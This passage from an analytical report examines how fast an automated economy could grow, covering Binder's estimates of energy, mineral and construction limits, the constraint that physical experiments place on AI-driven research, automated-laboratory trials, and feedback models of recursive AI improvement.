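Energy slows growth more than any other physical limit, and oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into making today's capital, for example in smelting, cement and construction. Doubling that capital would use 700–1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. Expanding it fivefold would use 2,500–3,500 billion, far more than remains. At a growth rate of 0.59, capital grows fivefold in less than three years.

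Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The economy would therefore have to switch to other sources of electricity within a few doublings. The next table shows how this switch would affect the emergency rate. The figures include robot and computing costs but don't account for construction lags or consumption.

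| Energy supply | Rate | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times costlier | 0.58 | 79% | 1.2 years |
| Wind, 2030 costs | 0.65 | 92% | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 65% | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 45% | 1.9 years |

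Solar and nuclear power slow an economy's growth because they need a lot of equipment before they produce any electricity, and an economy that doubles every year has little time to wait for equipment to recoup its cost. A gas-fired power station is cheap to build and burns fuel only as it runs.

The main results understate this problem. Binder says the 0.70 in his third row covers both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, but his electric cases give 0.45 for solar and 0.50 for nuclear. Applying his construction lags and consumption to those figures gives about 0.20 and 0.23, or growth of 22–25% a year. This estimate roughly combines his results without rerunning his model, but it suggests that an automated economy without fossil fuels would take more than three years to double and would fall short of explosive growth, unless its methods improved on those of 2017.

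The solar case may even be too optimistic, because emergency hours require factories to run all night and four hours of batteries can't power them that long. The estimates also leave out extra transmission lines and backup power. A mix of sources would help, since wind does much better than solar with batteries, but Binder doesn't model how much wind power the available sites could supply.

### Minerals

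Minerals matter much less than fuel. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Mining is a small part of the economy, and iron, the metal that industry needs most, is abundant. Even at ten times today's extraction, mining a tonne of iron would take only 1.4 times as much capital as it does today.

Copper is the most limiting of the widely used metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. The marginal ore would then contain 0.37% copper. Halving the grade doubles the rock that must be processed for each tonne of copper, and the capital needed rises in proportion, so a tonne from this ore would take 1.4 times as much capital as it does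 now. In an economy ten times larger, the grade would be about 0.15% and a tonne would take 3.3 times as much capital as now.

In rock that is less than roughly 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Well before ore grades fall that low, industry could switch much of its wiring to aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

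Some rarer elements are harder to replace. One type of hydrogen plant needs iridium, and the world produces only seven or eight tonnes of it a year. Dysprosium, used in heat-resistant magnets, makes up a tiny fraction of rare-earth ore, so getting more of it means mining 50–100 times its weight in other elements. Alternatives exist for both, but magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong. That could matter for robots, which need many compact motors.

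### Construction time and specialised equipment

Construction time slows growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and concrete but produces nothing. Binder models this delay as the average wait between making a component and using it, which is about half the construction time. His main case assumes a wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which corresponds to factories that take about a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

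Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with an economy that has only one kind of capital:

g = k × e^(−g × L)

*k* is the growth rate without delays, and *L* is the average wait in years. When *k* is 0.79 and *L* is 0.5, growth is 0.59, almost the same as the full model's 0.58. Delays matter more as machines get more productive. With a one-year wait, quadrupling *k* from 0.8 to 3.2 raises growth only from 0.49 to 1.08.

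Longer construction times would slow growth but not stop it. If buildings took four years to complete, with an average wait of two years, the growth rate before fuel costs and consumption would be about 0.48. Construction time is a bigger problem for nuclear power than the energy table suggests, because nuclear plants are among the slowest projects to build.

Specialised equipment is harder to assess because the data are too coarse. Binder has capital figures for only about 70 broad industries and applies each figure to all the detailed industries within that group. A chip factory, which is extremely expensive for what it produces, is therefore treated as needing only as much capital as the average electronics maker. Correcting this would probably change the long-run growth rate only modestly, because electronics would be just 6.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. When a reader raised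 the subject, Binder replied that he didn't see chips becoming the bottleneck but might be missing them inside a larger sector.

A shortage of chips or transformers matters most at the start. Part 3 counts the three months it takes to build a large transformer but leaves out the years customers wait in the queue. This is correct for steady growth, because by then the economy would have built enough transformer factories to remove the queue. Until then, the queue would also slow growth.

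### The transition from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. In the two-sector example, suppose that 70 of the 100 machines make consumer goods that people refuse to give up. The other 30 build 15 new machines in the first year, and 10 of those replace worn-out ones. The number of machines grows by 5%, although the same technology allows 40% with the right mix. If all the extra machines go into materials and machine-building, the total number of machines doubles in 6.5 years, again in another 3 years, and again in another 2.5.

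The American economy is similarly unbalanced. At the fastest growth rate, construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the fastest route between the two. It divides the economy into 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, take longest because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the whole economy's size, since every industry needs energy.

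| Maximum share of GDP reinvested | Average construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Average growth in that period | Second doubling | Average growth in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 31% | 1.9 years | 44% |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 17% | 2.3 years | 35% |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 13% | 2.6 years | 31% |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 20% | 2.8 years | 28% |
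| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 14% | 3.2 years | 24% |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | 11% | More than 3.3 years | Below 24% |

With realistic lags, the energy supply grows by 11–17% a year at first. That is faster than China's economy grew during its boom, but it isn't explosive, and it comes only after full automation. Growth passes 30% a year during the second doubling if people reinvest half of GDP, and later if they reinvest 30% of GDP. Other industries grow faster than utilities, so growth in total physical output might reach 30% sooner. On the other hand, these model runs assume energy still comes from today's fuels.

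Reusing existing buildings and equipment would save only a few months, because most are still in use or, like houses, can't help make machines. Slow initial investment is only a limited obstacle, because the automated sector reinvests everything it makes. In a simpler version of the model, output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into the sector, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%.

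Binder expects competition for machinery and construction workers to raise the prices of physical goods in the early years, so those years might not feel like abundance. More people might even work in factories while the boom lasted.

### Forethought's estimate and other doubling times

Forethought's estimate that robots would double in about a year agrees with Binder's main result. It also assumes current physical technology and covers the factories and infrastructure that support the robots. The note forecasts a later stage based on nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build structures within physical limits.

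Binder's model also produces a robot doubling time of roughly a year once growth is steady. The number of robots in the model passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. He compares this with Epoch AI's work on the supply of parts for humanoids, which found that production of 5–15 million a year by 2030 was plausible if demand surged, and that mature types of robot had doubled in 10–16 months. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had used a cruder method to estimate that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate its own equipment in about a year. He then reduced his estimate to five weeks, mostly by assuming that everything was five times smaller.

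The agreement on a year is some evidence that Binder hasn't made a large arithmetical error. It is weaker evidence of how fast an automated industry could actually grow, because the estimates share the most important assumptions and their authors read one another's work. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note, commented on Binder's drafts.

The doubling time for robots is also a poor guide to how fast everything else grows. Robot-making would be only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so the number of robots could double every year for several years by taking resources from other uses, but electricity couldn't grow that way. Forethought's one-year doubling time for robots is therefore compatible with a doubling time of four or five years for the energy supply.

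### Testing the method

The calculation doesn't depend on unusual features of American industry. Binder repeated it for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and current hours, and excluded Ireland and Britain because of faulty data. The others average 0.54, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The American rate is 0.54 in this dataset and 0.61 in the more detailed American one. Finer detail raises the rate because the model can leave out the parts of an industry that growth doesn't need. Broad averages therefore bias the rate down, but they also bias it up by hiding scarce or expensive components.

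The assumption of a closed economy is reasonable for the world as a whole, which has no one to trade with, but it overstates the growth rate for a single country, at least at first. A country that imports its advanced chips would have to build its own chip industry or persuade its suppliers to expand as fast as it does.

The estimates are also too high because they leave out constraints from permits and sites. Part 3 assumes that AGI eliminates all regulatory time. If a permit takes three years but ties up no materials, it mainly delays the start, and companies can apply early for the plants they'll want later. A limit on how many power stations or mines a country approves each year, which the model doesn't include, would be much more serious because it would cap output however productive the machines were. Binder answers that construction would move to places with looser rules. This is more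 convincing for robot factories than for mines, which have to be built where the ore is.

The largest downward bias comes from production methods that suit human workers. Firms own offices, buy payroll services and pay for driver's cabs, none of which robots need. They also buy equipment that lasts for decades, which makes sense at an interest rate of 5%. But if the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. The machine would be a negligible part of the economy for most of that time, so cheaper machines that wore out sooner would be better. Part 3 estimates how much such changes would add, assuming emergency hours and shorter construction lags, before subtracting fuel costs and consumption.

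| Production methods | Rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other provisions for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| The same, with the most aggressive estimates for equipment | 1.41 | 6 months |
| Each good made by the cheapest suitable method since 1947 | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

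The last row reflects a fall in the von Neumann rate of the American economy, which has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with expensive machinery. That saved money when wages were high. If robots made labour cheap, an old-style steel mill with many workers and few machines would again be the better investment.

Binder's central range in Part 3 is 1–2, which means doubling every four to eight months. The 0.88 is the most credible improvement, because few people would dispute that robots don't need offices. The others are much less certain. The AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, without data on actual designs. The historical comparison covers only 97 of the 398 types of goods. Binder also didn't recalculate resource depletion for these methods, although faster growth would use up oil sooner.

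The upward and downward biases are similar in size, and the evidence for the largest ones on each side is incomplete. A rate of around 0.6 with everything reinvested remains a reasonable central estimate for an automated economy that still burns fossil fuels. Without fossil fuels, 0.4 is a better estimate unless production methods improve.

None of this shows how likely full automation is. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for Forethought's podcast in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum correctly objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

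### Does a slow-growth forecast deny full automation?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder concludes from his numbers that if AI can fully automate the economy, growth forecasts of a few percentage points are too low by an order of magnitude, and no combination of resource constraints and construction lags could slow growth enough to make them right. He argues that a forecast of slow growth therefore implies that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

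Binder is largely right about physical output, as long as governments permit the expansion. Even if people consume 80% of GDP, utilities in his transition model double in under six years before lags, which is at least 12% a year. At the fully adjusted rate of 0.59, growth would be as low as 4% only if people reinvested less than 7% of net output. Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2023 that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow, and Binder's model lets them do so. Growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of 0.26. For mining and drilling alone to push the rate of 0.79 below that, the capital needed for extraction would have to rise more than tenfold.

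But the argument is much stronger against forecasts of 4% growth than in favour of 30%. Even with full automation, electrification, lags and ordinary consumption together bring growth down to the low twenties. How much people save is also an economic question, and Binder himself says there is no good reason to trust any particular model of it.

Timing also weakens his claim. Moll and Imas's forecast ends in about 2041. Someone who expected full automation in 2040 could accept every number in Binder's model and still agree with them, because the first doubling would have barely begun when their forecast ends. Most slow-growth forecasts cover only the next ten or fifteen years, so they deny only that full automation will come early in that period. Many of the forecasters say so.

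Some sceptics of explosive growth expect very powerful AI. The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts an intelligence explosion but rejects sustained explosive growth, partly because of falling returns to research. Falling returns don't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no research. To dispute it, a sceptic who accepts full automation has to argue that people won't want the extra output, governments won't allow it, or it will hardly show up in GDP.

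## Whether physical experiments limit research done by AI

Binder's calculation leaves out new ideas. AI could also speed up growth by doing research, but sceptics reply that research has physical bottlenecks too. For example, a chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish, however fast they think.

### How research effort becomes growth

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula for how much new knowledge a given research effort yields:

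dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

*A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If *φ* is 1, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If *φ* is lower, each further 1% of improvement takes more effort than the last.

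The evidence puts *φ* far below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing US TFP growth by the number of researchers that US research spending could pay for. Since the 1930s that number had risen 23-fold while growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold. It halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and most of the listed companies they examined.

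If *λ* is 1, their figures for the whole economy imply that 1 − *φ* is 3.4, so doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% gain more than ten times as hard. For computer chips the value is 0.2, so doubling a chip's density makes the next 1% gain only 15% harder. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly because chips have improved so much. Some of the economy-wide decline in research productivity may have other causes. For example, firms may do more research to defend their market position, which would make ideas look harder to find than they are.

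Suppose AI multiplied research effort overnight, and effort then stayed at the new level. The table uses 1 − *φ* = 3.4, *λ* = 1 and initial TFP growth of 1.5% a year.

| Sudden rise in research effort | TFP after ten years (today = 1) | Average growth per year | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 100-fold | 3.2 | 12% | 2.9% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 | 20% | 3.0% |

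Ten years after a one-time jump in research effort, growth is back to about 3% a year or less, however large the jump, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Growth stays fast only if research effort keeps rising. For total factor productivity to grow by 30% a year, effort would have to double about every nine months. Copies of an AI model could multiply that fast if enough chips were available, but laboratories and test equipment have never multiplied at that rate.

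### Thinking and experimenting

Research combines thinking, such as reading, designing and analysing, with experimenting, which needs equipment, materials and someone to run the tests. The weak-link formula applies to these two inputs as it does to tasks in production. If thinking is half of research costs and becomes unlimited, research output rises to 1.35 times its original level at σ = 0.3, 2 times at 0.5 and 8 times at 0.75.

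Those figures keep the number of experiments constant. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also reasons from cost shares, but he gives the laboratory a fixed budget and lets it put whatever it saves on thinking into more experiments. If thinking took half the budget, the laboratory can now run twice as many experiments, which doubles each of the gains.

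| Thinking's share of research costs | Use of the savings | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | More experiments | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | None | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 90% | More experiments | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains from AI in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

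Most of his examples use a σ of 0.5, which he takes from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. That study covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a σ below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. But it measured how researchers on a team combine, so it is indirect evidence about how ideas and experiments do. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. That fits a low σ, although economics might have slowed down without computers, since ideas were getting harder to find all along.

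Wages make up about two thirds of research spending. If AI made machines infinitely productive at every research task they now do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If this applied to only half of non-wage spending, because the other half pays for things like microscopes, accelerators and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Automating the researchers' own tasks would speed up progress much more. A tenfold speed-up is possible once AI has taken over somewhat more than half of those tasks, though the machines would have to be almost infinitely productive. If AI took over 80% of them, the machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as research machines are now. If AI took over 90% and became infinitely productive at them, progress would be at most 225 times as fast.

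That last figure is too high if research needs physical experiments, because it applies only when instruments are infinitely productive too. Suppose half of the non-wage spending pays for instruments, materials and buildings that AI does not improve. The ceiling then falls from 225 to 18. Even if machines took over every human task, including manual laboratory work, the ceiling would be only 36. By the method of the first table, a sudden 36-fold rise would multiply TFP by 2.4 in ten years, or 9% a year. Output would grow faster than TFP as firms added machines. Research with a fixed budget could therefore raise growth far above today's rate, but sustaining 30% growth would be difficult.

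Benjamin Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", because the Baumol effect would hold back the whole economy if some research fields stayed slow.

### What money can and cannot speed up

Dario Amodei expects a great deal from AI research but also lists its limits. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, proposes that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra progress more intelligence brings when other inputs stay the same. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things would still hold them back:

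- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people
- the laws of physics

Money can relax some of these limits. Physicists could build a larger accelerator, and a laboratory short of microscopes can buy more. Research takes about 3% of the economy, according to Benjamin Jones, so a country that raised this to 12% could pay for four times as many experiments. But money cannot make an animal age faster. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals take months or more, and those on people often take years, or decades for questions about long-term health.

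Researchers can shorten a project by running more trials in parallel, though the cost rises steeply. Suppose a project involves ten decisions with ten options each, and the best option at each step depends on the earlier choices. In each three-month round, researchers can settle one decision or test combinations of several at once.

| Decisions settled per round | Total time | Experiments needed |
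|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | 100 |
| 2 | 15 months | 500 |
| 5 | 6 months | 200,000 |
| 10 | 3 months | 10 billion |

Better judgement could reduce the number of experiments needed. If AI could narrow each decision to the two most promising options, testing every combination at once would require only 1,024 experiments. The project would then take three months, which is the minimum because each experiment lasts that long. Intelligence can therefore save time even when it cannot speed up any single experiment. This is the best reply to the claim that faster thinking is useless without faster experiments, but it works only if AI can rule out bad options without testing them.

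Amodei has historical evidence that research is often limited by a shortage of good judgement. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. CRISPR, now a tool for editing genes, is part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Slow experiments don't explain a delay that long. It is harder to tell how common such cases are, because he draws his examples from famous successes.

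He concludes that AI could compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments would have to succeed the first time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar ratio to technology in general, arguing that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If incomes grow by 2% a year, a century of growth in ten years is 22% a year, which is still short of explosive. Under the first table's assumptions, it would also require research effort to rise about 320-fold at once, far beyond the 36-fold maximum that a fixed budget for instruments allows.

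Some of the delay in testing and approving drugs comes from weak drugs and paperwork. A typical cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. Testing a drug with twice the effect takes roughly a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a very effective drug to get through testing in about a year. But a one-year trial cannot show whether a treatment causes harm after ten years. To test drugs against ageing quickly, researchers would need a biomarker, such as a blood test, that reliably predicts lifespan. They could check a candidate biomarker using data from people already followed for decades, but they could not be sure that it still predicted lifespan in people who took a new drug.

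These waits matter more for health than for explosive growth, since factories can multiply without new medicines. Growth depends more on how long it takes to build and test new machines. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

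### Simulation

Simulation replaces experiments with calculation, which raises the share of research costs that goes to thinking. If it replaced half of all experimental work, experiments would fall from a half to a quarter of the original costs. With savings spent on experiments, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 4 to 16.

AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shape of proteins, is the standard example of AI replacing lab work. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, describes it as replacing years of bench work with seconds of computing. He lists three conditions for this kind of success: too many possibilities to search one by one, a clear measure of a good answer, and enough data or a way to simulate it. Predicting protein structure met all three. For many other questions in biology, such as whether a drug will help patients without hurting them, there isn't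 enough data.

Even AlphaFold replaced only one step of drug design, and Benjamin Jones argues that it has not sped up the whole process by very much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures had previously been unavailable, relative to proteins whose structures were already known. This is a gain for science, but it also seems to have created more demand for laboratory experiments.

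### Evidence from automated laboratories

Robots can run more experiments than people have time to run. In a self-driving laboratory, software studies the results so far, chooses the next experiments and sends them to automated equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes are more serious there than in a chatbot, because a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

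The largest recent trial with published numbers connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a test tube with the machinery of cells but without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, interpreted the data and proposed new hypotheses, and the laboratory ran 36,000 experiments over six months, according to R&D World. That is about 200 a day. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the protein cost 40% less than with the previous best method and that each litre yielded 27% more. The new cost was $422 a gram, which implies that the old one was about $700.

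OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated trial and error as the bottleneck in much of life science, and says autonomous laboratories exist to remove it. The trial, which cut costs by 40%, supports this for one kind of problem. It optimised a known process for a single protein, a standard benchmark that glows, so the equipment could measure success with light. The method uses no living cells, so nobody had to wait for cells to grow. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. The trial also doesn't show how much GPT-5 sped up the research, because it compared the result with the previous best recipe and not with a human team that had the same robots. Still, GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might choose its experiments better.

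Chemists have automated other kinds of testing. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a group that has built seven self-driving laboratories, for products ranging from medicines to polymers. In one project, robots made metal alloy powders, and the group tested 30 of them in two hours as catalysts for converting carbon dioxide. Carnegie Mellon University has a shared laboratory of 60,000 square feet with more than 80 major instruments. Scientists describe an experiment in ordinary language, software simulates it to check for hazards, and mobile robots carry the samples between machines. Researchers can each run many more experiments in such facilities, and sharing them spreads the cost of the instruments. But two hours of testing cannot show whether a catalyst will still work after a year.

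The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, shows that checking results can be harder than producing them. Its 2023 paper in *Nature* became known for the discovery of 43 new materials. *Nature* has since published a correction, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that the laboratory made target compounds, but that nobody should treat the 43 as a settled discovery of new materials. Identifying what a robot has made, and whether it is new, still takes careful measurement and independent replication. An AI that ran many more experiments would need many more of these checks.

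Evidence from ordinary science is broader but harder to interpret. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which natural scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. The range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. The publication figure probably overstates the effect of AI, since productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery when ideas are getting harder to find. In drug research, AI helped most with moderately novel drugs and at firms with enough expertise to filter out false positives.

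### Fields where checking is cheap

Progress has been faster in mathematics and software because a computer can often check the answer. An AI can write a thousand attempts at a proof or a program and keep the one that works, and each failure uses only computing time. In biology or materials science, each failure uses up materials and machine time, and the results are noisy. Halving the random error in a measurement takes four times as many repeats.

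Research on AI itself lies in between. Its experiments are training runs, which need chips and electricity but no laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back AI researchers however clever they become. Even so, the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

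Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI now improves itself enough for its progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, for that to happen, a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see signs that the effect is getting stronger. Even if it passed 15%, AI might improve mostly at the kind of optimisation that AI research needs, without getting much better at other valuable work.

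### Feedback between fields

Most of these calculations consider one research field at a time. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one field speed up research in others. Better chips, for example, let more AI researchers run, and those researchers can then work on software, materials or the next chip. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, if two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas: technological feedback between research fields, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.

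The simplest case has only one field, AI software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it works. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *C* the computing power available. The number of AI researchers is then *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them on the same chips. Putting this into the idea production function in place of *R* gives

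dA/dt = c × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

Growth accelerates if *λ* + *φ* is above 1, which is the same as saying that *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is above 1. This ratio measures the strength of the feedback. If AI also does all the research on chips, the strengths of the two loops add up, so the condition becomes

λ/(1 − φ_software) + λ/(1 − φ_chips) > 1

Two feedback loops with strengths of 0.6 would each fade out alone but would accelerate together, because their combined strength exceeds 1. With a *λ* of 1, the historical estimates by Bloom and colleagues give a strength of 5 for chips but only 0.29 for the economy as a whole. Outside computing, technological feedback is thus well below 1, and reinvested output has to supply the remaining 0.71. That is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 for physical inputs.

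Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to past trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

A rough calculation indicates how fast automation might have to proceed. If σ is 0.5 and the savings from automation are spent on the remaining work, halving the share of research that machines cannot do in unlimited quantities raises the ceiling on research output fourfold. For TFP to grow by 30% a year, research output must quadruple about every 19 months, so the remaining share must halve that often. If it starts at 50%, only about 0.6% can remain after ten years. That is conceivable for software, but in fields that depend on experiments it would require AI to replace or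 automate nearly all laboratory work. The finding on bottlenecks is therefore correct as a statement about the model, but it leaves open whether automation can move that quickly in the physical sciences.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the improvement of chip technology 65%, and the production of more chips 80%. So the proponents are most confident about the most physical of the three loops. This makes sense, since making more chips of an existing design needs no new ideas. But chip factories take time to build, so this loop would run more slowly than the software loop.

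Two recent papers give reasons to doubt that growth would accelerate all the way to a singularity. Trammell objects to the exponent *λ*, which implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In his model, the technology for dividing up and coordinating research limits how many researchers can be useful at once. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, and in the worst case growth rises to a higher rate but stops accelerating. Nobody has measured which case applies. Ord shows that a singularity also requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero, which is impossible if every round includes an experiment of fixed length. Neither argument rules out explosive growth, which would already occur if each round took a year and raised output by 30%.

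The proponents' last answer to the shortage of experiments is the economic loop, since factories also make laboratory equipment. If automated industry expanded by 30% a year and the number of experiments grew at the same rate, the idea production function with a 1 − *φ* of 3.4 would give technological progress of about 8% a year, five times today's rate. Better technology would then make the machines cheaper and speed up the expansion. But this progress depends on an industrial expansion already under way, so it cannot explain how the expansion begins. In the early years, AI would have to do its research with laboratories and instruments that people built for far fewer researchers.

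## What complete growth models predict as the assumptions change

Better machines take over more tasks, the extra output pays for more machines and research, and the research improves the machines further. Three recent models of the whole economy include this feedback loop. Their predictions for annual growth in the late 2020s range from about 2% to more than 20%, although all three set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1.

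### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti use American history to set the numbers in their forecast. They split growth in total factor productivity into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity on every task. The second part is the extra gain on the tasks that machines do. In private business between 1950 and 2023, productivity grew by about 1.2% a year, which is roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Nearly all of this growth came from machines improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti defend the low figure for people by arguing that, without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate of 1950.

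Moving a task from a worker to a machine normally adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as the machine improves. An AI system that has only just become cheap enough to replace a worker therefore does little for growth initially. An exception would be an AI that suddenly did the same work at a tenth of the cost.

Freezing automation in 1950 also removes 87% of later productivity growth for this reason, because the second part of the formula shrinks as capital's share does. For individual industries, Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987. Carmaking then loses 57% of its productivity growth, retail and software lose 50%, and computer manufacturing loses only 20%. These losses are smaller than 87% mainly because they have had less time to build up. The 87% also depends on σ. It falls to 57% when σ is 0.1 and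 rises to 134% when σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen since 1950 if automation had been frozen.

Jones and Tonetti measured automation by having ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The list leaves out work that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, so the 81% does not describe today's jobs.

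In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results. They considered hiring research assistants to do the job from the historical literature but thought it would be too much work. They plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

### The two simulations

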